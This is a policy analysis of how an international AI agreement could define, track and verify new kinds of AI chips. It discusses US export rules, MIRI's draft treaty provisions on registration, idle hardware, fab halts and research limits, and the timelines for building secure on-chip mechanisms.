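The January 2025 version of 3A090 also covers chips that regulators have never seen. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, it must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip. It can overcome this presumption with performance figures from an approved or authorised designer.

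It can also do so by showing that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The foundry can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the process's transistor density, so it does not have to understand what the chip does.

This approach would catch some processors that TPP misses. Lightmatter's processor has 50 billion transistors, so if its electronics use one of these processes, a foundry would have to presume that it was an AI chip despite its low TPP. But the approach would still miss purely optical devices with few transistors and chips made with older processes.

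A treaty could not copy the US list of approved designers, which names 33 companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Cerebras and Nvidia, and excludes any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Even if the parties added Huawei, a statement from Huawei would not reassure the US government, and one from Nvidia would not reassure the Chinese government. The US rule does not let a foundry rely on performance figures from a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. An agreement would have to release chips from the presumption on the basis of measurements that both sides could check.

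### Six ways to deal with new hardware

Once a new chip falls within the definition, the parties must decide whether its owner may use it. The table compares six options and lists the likely objectors to each, based on who would bear the burden.

| Option | Main cost | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the other parties of new chip types | Reveals product plans | Chip designers and armed forces |
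| Approve each type before mass production | Delays new products | Nvidia, Huawei, Google and their customers |
| Revise the rules regularly | Repeated negotiations | The state that benefits from the current wording |
| Keep unverifiable hardware switched off | Expensive chips stand idle | Owners of the chips that are hardest to check |
| Halt AI chip production at fabs that inspectors cannot track | Lost production | The fabs and their governments |
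| Restrict hardware research | Loses cheaper and more efficient computing | The chip industry, universities and countries trying to catch up |

MIRI's draft agreement would require states to register their large clusters within 120 days, listing the type, number and connections of the chips, and to update the register at least every 90 days. States would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A verifier might therefore learn about a new chip type only just before it is first installed. If states instead had to give notice when the fab made the first logic dies, the verifier would know about 16 weeks before the finished chips shipped. That might be enough time to plan a power calibration, but probably not to build a reader for a new kind of link.

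An agreement could require new chips to be approved before production. The January 2026 US rule offers a small-scale model. Before an exporter ships H200-class chips to China, an independent laboratory must test a sample of its own choosing to confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. An agreement would need a laboratory that both sides accepted, or one from each side.

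Approval could also require the maker to supply information that other checks need, such as rounding rules and technical details of the links. This would give Huawei and Google a reason to disclose it. But if the review took six months and a new generation appeared every year, each chip would lose half its time as the newest model. Makers could reduce the delay by submitting prototypes, but that would risk exposing unfinished designs.

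MIRI's draft provides for a review conference every three years, but new chip generations arrive yearly. The draft therefore lets the head of its technical body change some limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. These changes expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves them.

The emergency power covers training thresholds, cluster sizes and the boundaries of restricted research, but does not mention the definition of an AI chip. If someone introduced a powerful processor outside that definition, lowering the permitted cluster size would not bring it under the agreement. The technical body could propose a new definition through the ordinary procedure, but either Council member could veto it, and the state that had developed the processor would have an obvious reason to do so.

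Article VII of MIRI's draft requires owners to switch off any "AI hardware" that nobody can verify. The draft defines this term as all computer hardware for training and running AI, whatever the manufacturing process, so the clause suits photonic machines better than the draft's definition of AI chips does.

Under this option, the owner of an unusual chip could not use it until someone found a way to monitor it, so the verifier would no longer have to find one for every such chip. At $30,000 per chip, a cluster of 10,000 H100-class chips could leave $300 million of hardware idle, and it would lose value with each new generation. China might see the rule as aimed at Ascend, whose links outsiders understand poorly, while Google could face the same problem with its optical pods. The Council veto also applies to the technical body's decisions, so each government could protect its own industry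 from a shutdown.

Article VI of the draft would stop AI chip production at any facility where tracking was not feasible or not in place. Production could resume once the technical body accepted the monitoring. The Executive Council could cap annual production to prevent a state from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement. The draft's commentary considers a ban on all new AI chips if monitoring fails altogether.

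A halt would be easier to apply to a known fab than to novel hardware. SMIC could stop making Ascend dies and continue making other chips, as long as inspectors could tell the two apart. The draft's commentary suggests recognising AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix circuits. Many analog and photonic processors have neither, so inspectors would need to look for other features.

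Article VIII goes furthest by restricting research. It covers advances in making AI-relevant chips and the "Design of more performant or more efficient AI chips". The technical body would decide whether to control or prohibit each kind of work. The draft's reason is that more efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide, while new manufacturing methods could produce chips that inspectors did not track.

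Such limits would slow the arrival of hardware that nobody knows how to verify, but they would also prevent ordinary savings in electricity and cost. China would probably find them especially hard to accept, because a freeze would preserve Nvidia's lead over Huawei. American companies might object to giving up future sales, and limits on publication could face constitutional challenges in the United States. Enforcement would also be difficult, because the draft estimates that the most relevant chip companies employ around a million people. It suggests monitoring the companies instead of each researcher.

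The first four options could work together. Notification would start the process, approval would set the conditions, and an off-by-default rule would apply until the maker met them. Regular revision would update the conditions as chips changed. Halting fabs and restricting research make more sense for an agreement like MIRI's, which is meant to stop progress in AI, than for one meant only to monitor what each side is doing.

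### Development takes longer than a chip generation

Some checks have to be part of a chip's design, so they cannot be ready when a new chip appears. Aarne, Fist and Withers, cited by Ansari, estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If companies began in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

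In that time, a company that releases a new chip generation every year would release at least five. Huawei plans two more generations by the end of 2028. A mechanism designed for one chip would be out of date before it was widely used, so it makes more sense to develop a standard security component that makers can carry over from one generation to the next. Both sides could then examine the component once and check only how each new chip connects to it.

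MIRI's draft relies on the same study to estimate that mechanisms that could resist a state that feared getting caught would take two to five years. Less secure versions might be ready within months. In November 2025 MIRI knew of no significant progress since the study appeared in 2024, so it did not shorten the estimate. It thought adding mechanisms to existing chips could take only one to two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips. Devices outside the chip could also arrive sooner.

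The four-year estimate for deployment may be too pessimistic if computing power matters more than the number of chips. Nvidia alone is expected to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the roughly 20 million that existed worldwide at the end of 2025. If every Nvidia chip made since January 2026 had included a secure mechanism, those chips would have provided more than half of the combined computing power by the end of the year.

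But MIRI's draft argues that risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. The 20 million older H100-equivalents could form 2,000 clusters of 10,000 each. Features built into new chips cannot solve that problem, so the parties would still have to monitor, retrofit or switch off older chips.

### Is the window closing?

Ansari's main argument is that hardware governance is practical while a few companies make the essential parts, because governments can put a new feature in most new chips by requiring it of those companies. He argues that this period is getting shorter and may be over by the time the necessary mechanisms are ready. The mechanisms he considers most important for treaties, including secure metering, proof of training and enforcement inside the chip, are also the least mature.

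He therefore suggests that governments adapt the performance counters chips already have for domestic rules, where companies are mostly cooperative. Meanwhile, engineers could develop separate, enclosed guarantee processors for agreements between rivals.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to remain concentrated in the coming years, so they worry less about it than about the falling amount of computing power that a violation requires. As that amount falls, hidden sites become smaller and covert fabs eventually become more feasible.

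The two views are compatible if one is about the number of factories and the other is about the number of governments that must agree. The number of advanced factories may remain small into the 2030s, especially if China's own lithography machines take as long as forecasters expect. But the number of governments that must agree is already growing. A feature required at TSMC would reach Nvidia's and Google's new chips without Beijing's consent, while new Ascend chips would get it only if China and Huawei cooperated. Outsiders have therefore largely lost the chance to impose a hardware standard on Chinese chips, though they could still negotiate one.

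That is a reason to start with measures that do not depend on a finished treaty. MIRI proposes reaching its agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. In that first stage, the United States and China could exchange specifications and a few sample chips before either allowed inspectors into a fab. Their laboratories could then calibrate power meters and compare how the chips round numbers while the chips were still new. Huawei and Nvidia already publish much of the performance data, so details of links and software would be more sensitive. Each company would want some assurance that the other would not use those details to improve its own products.
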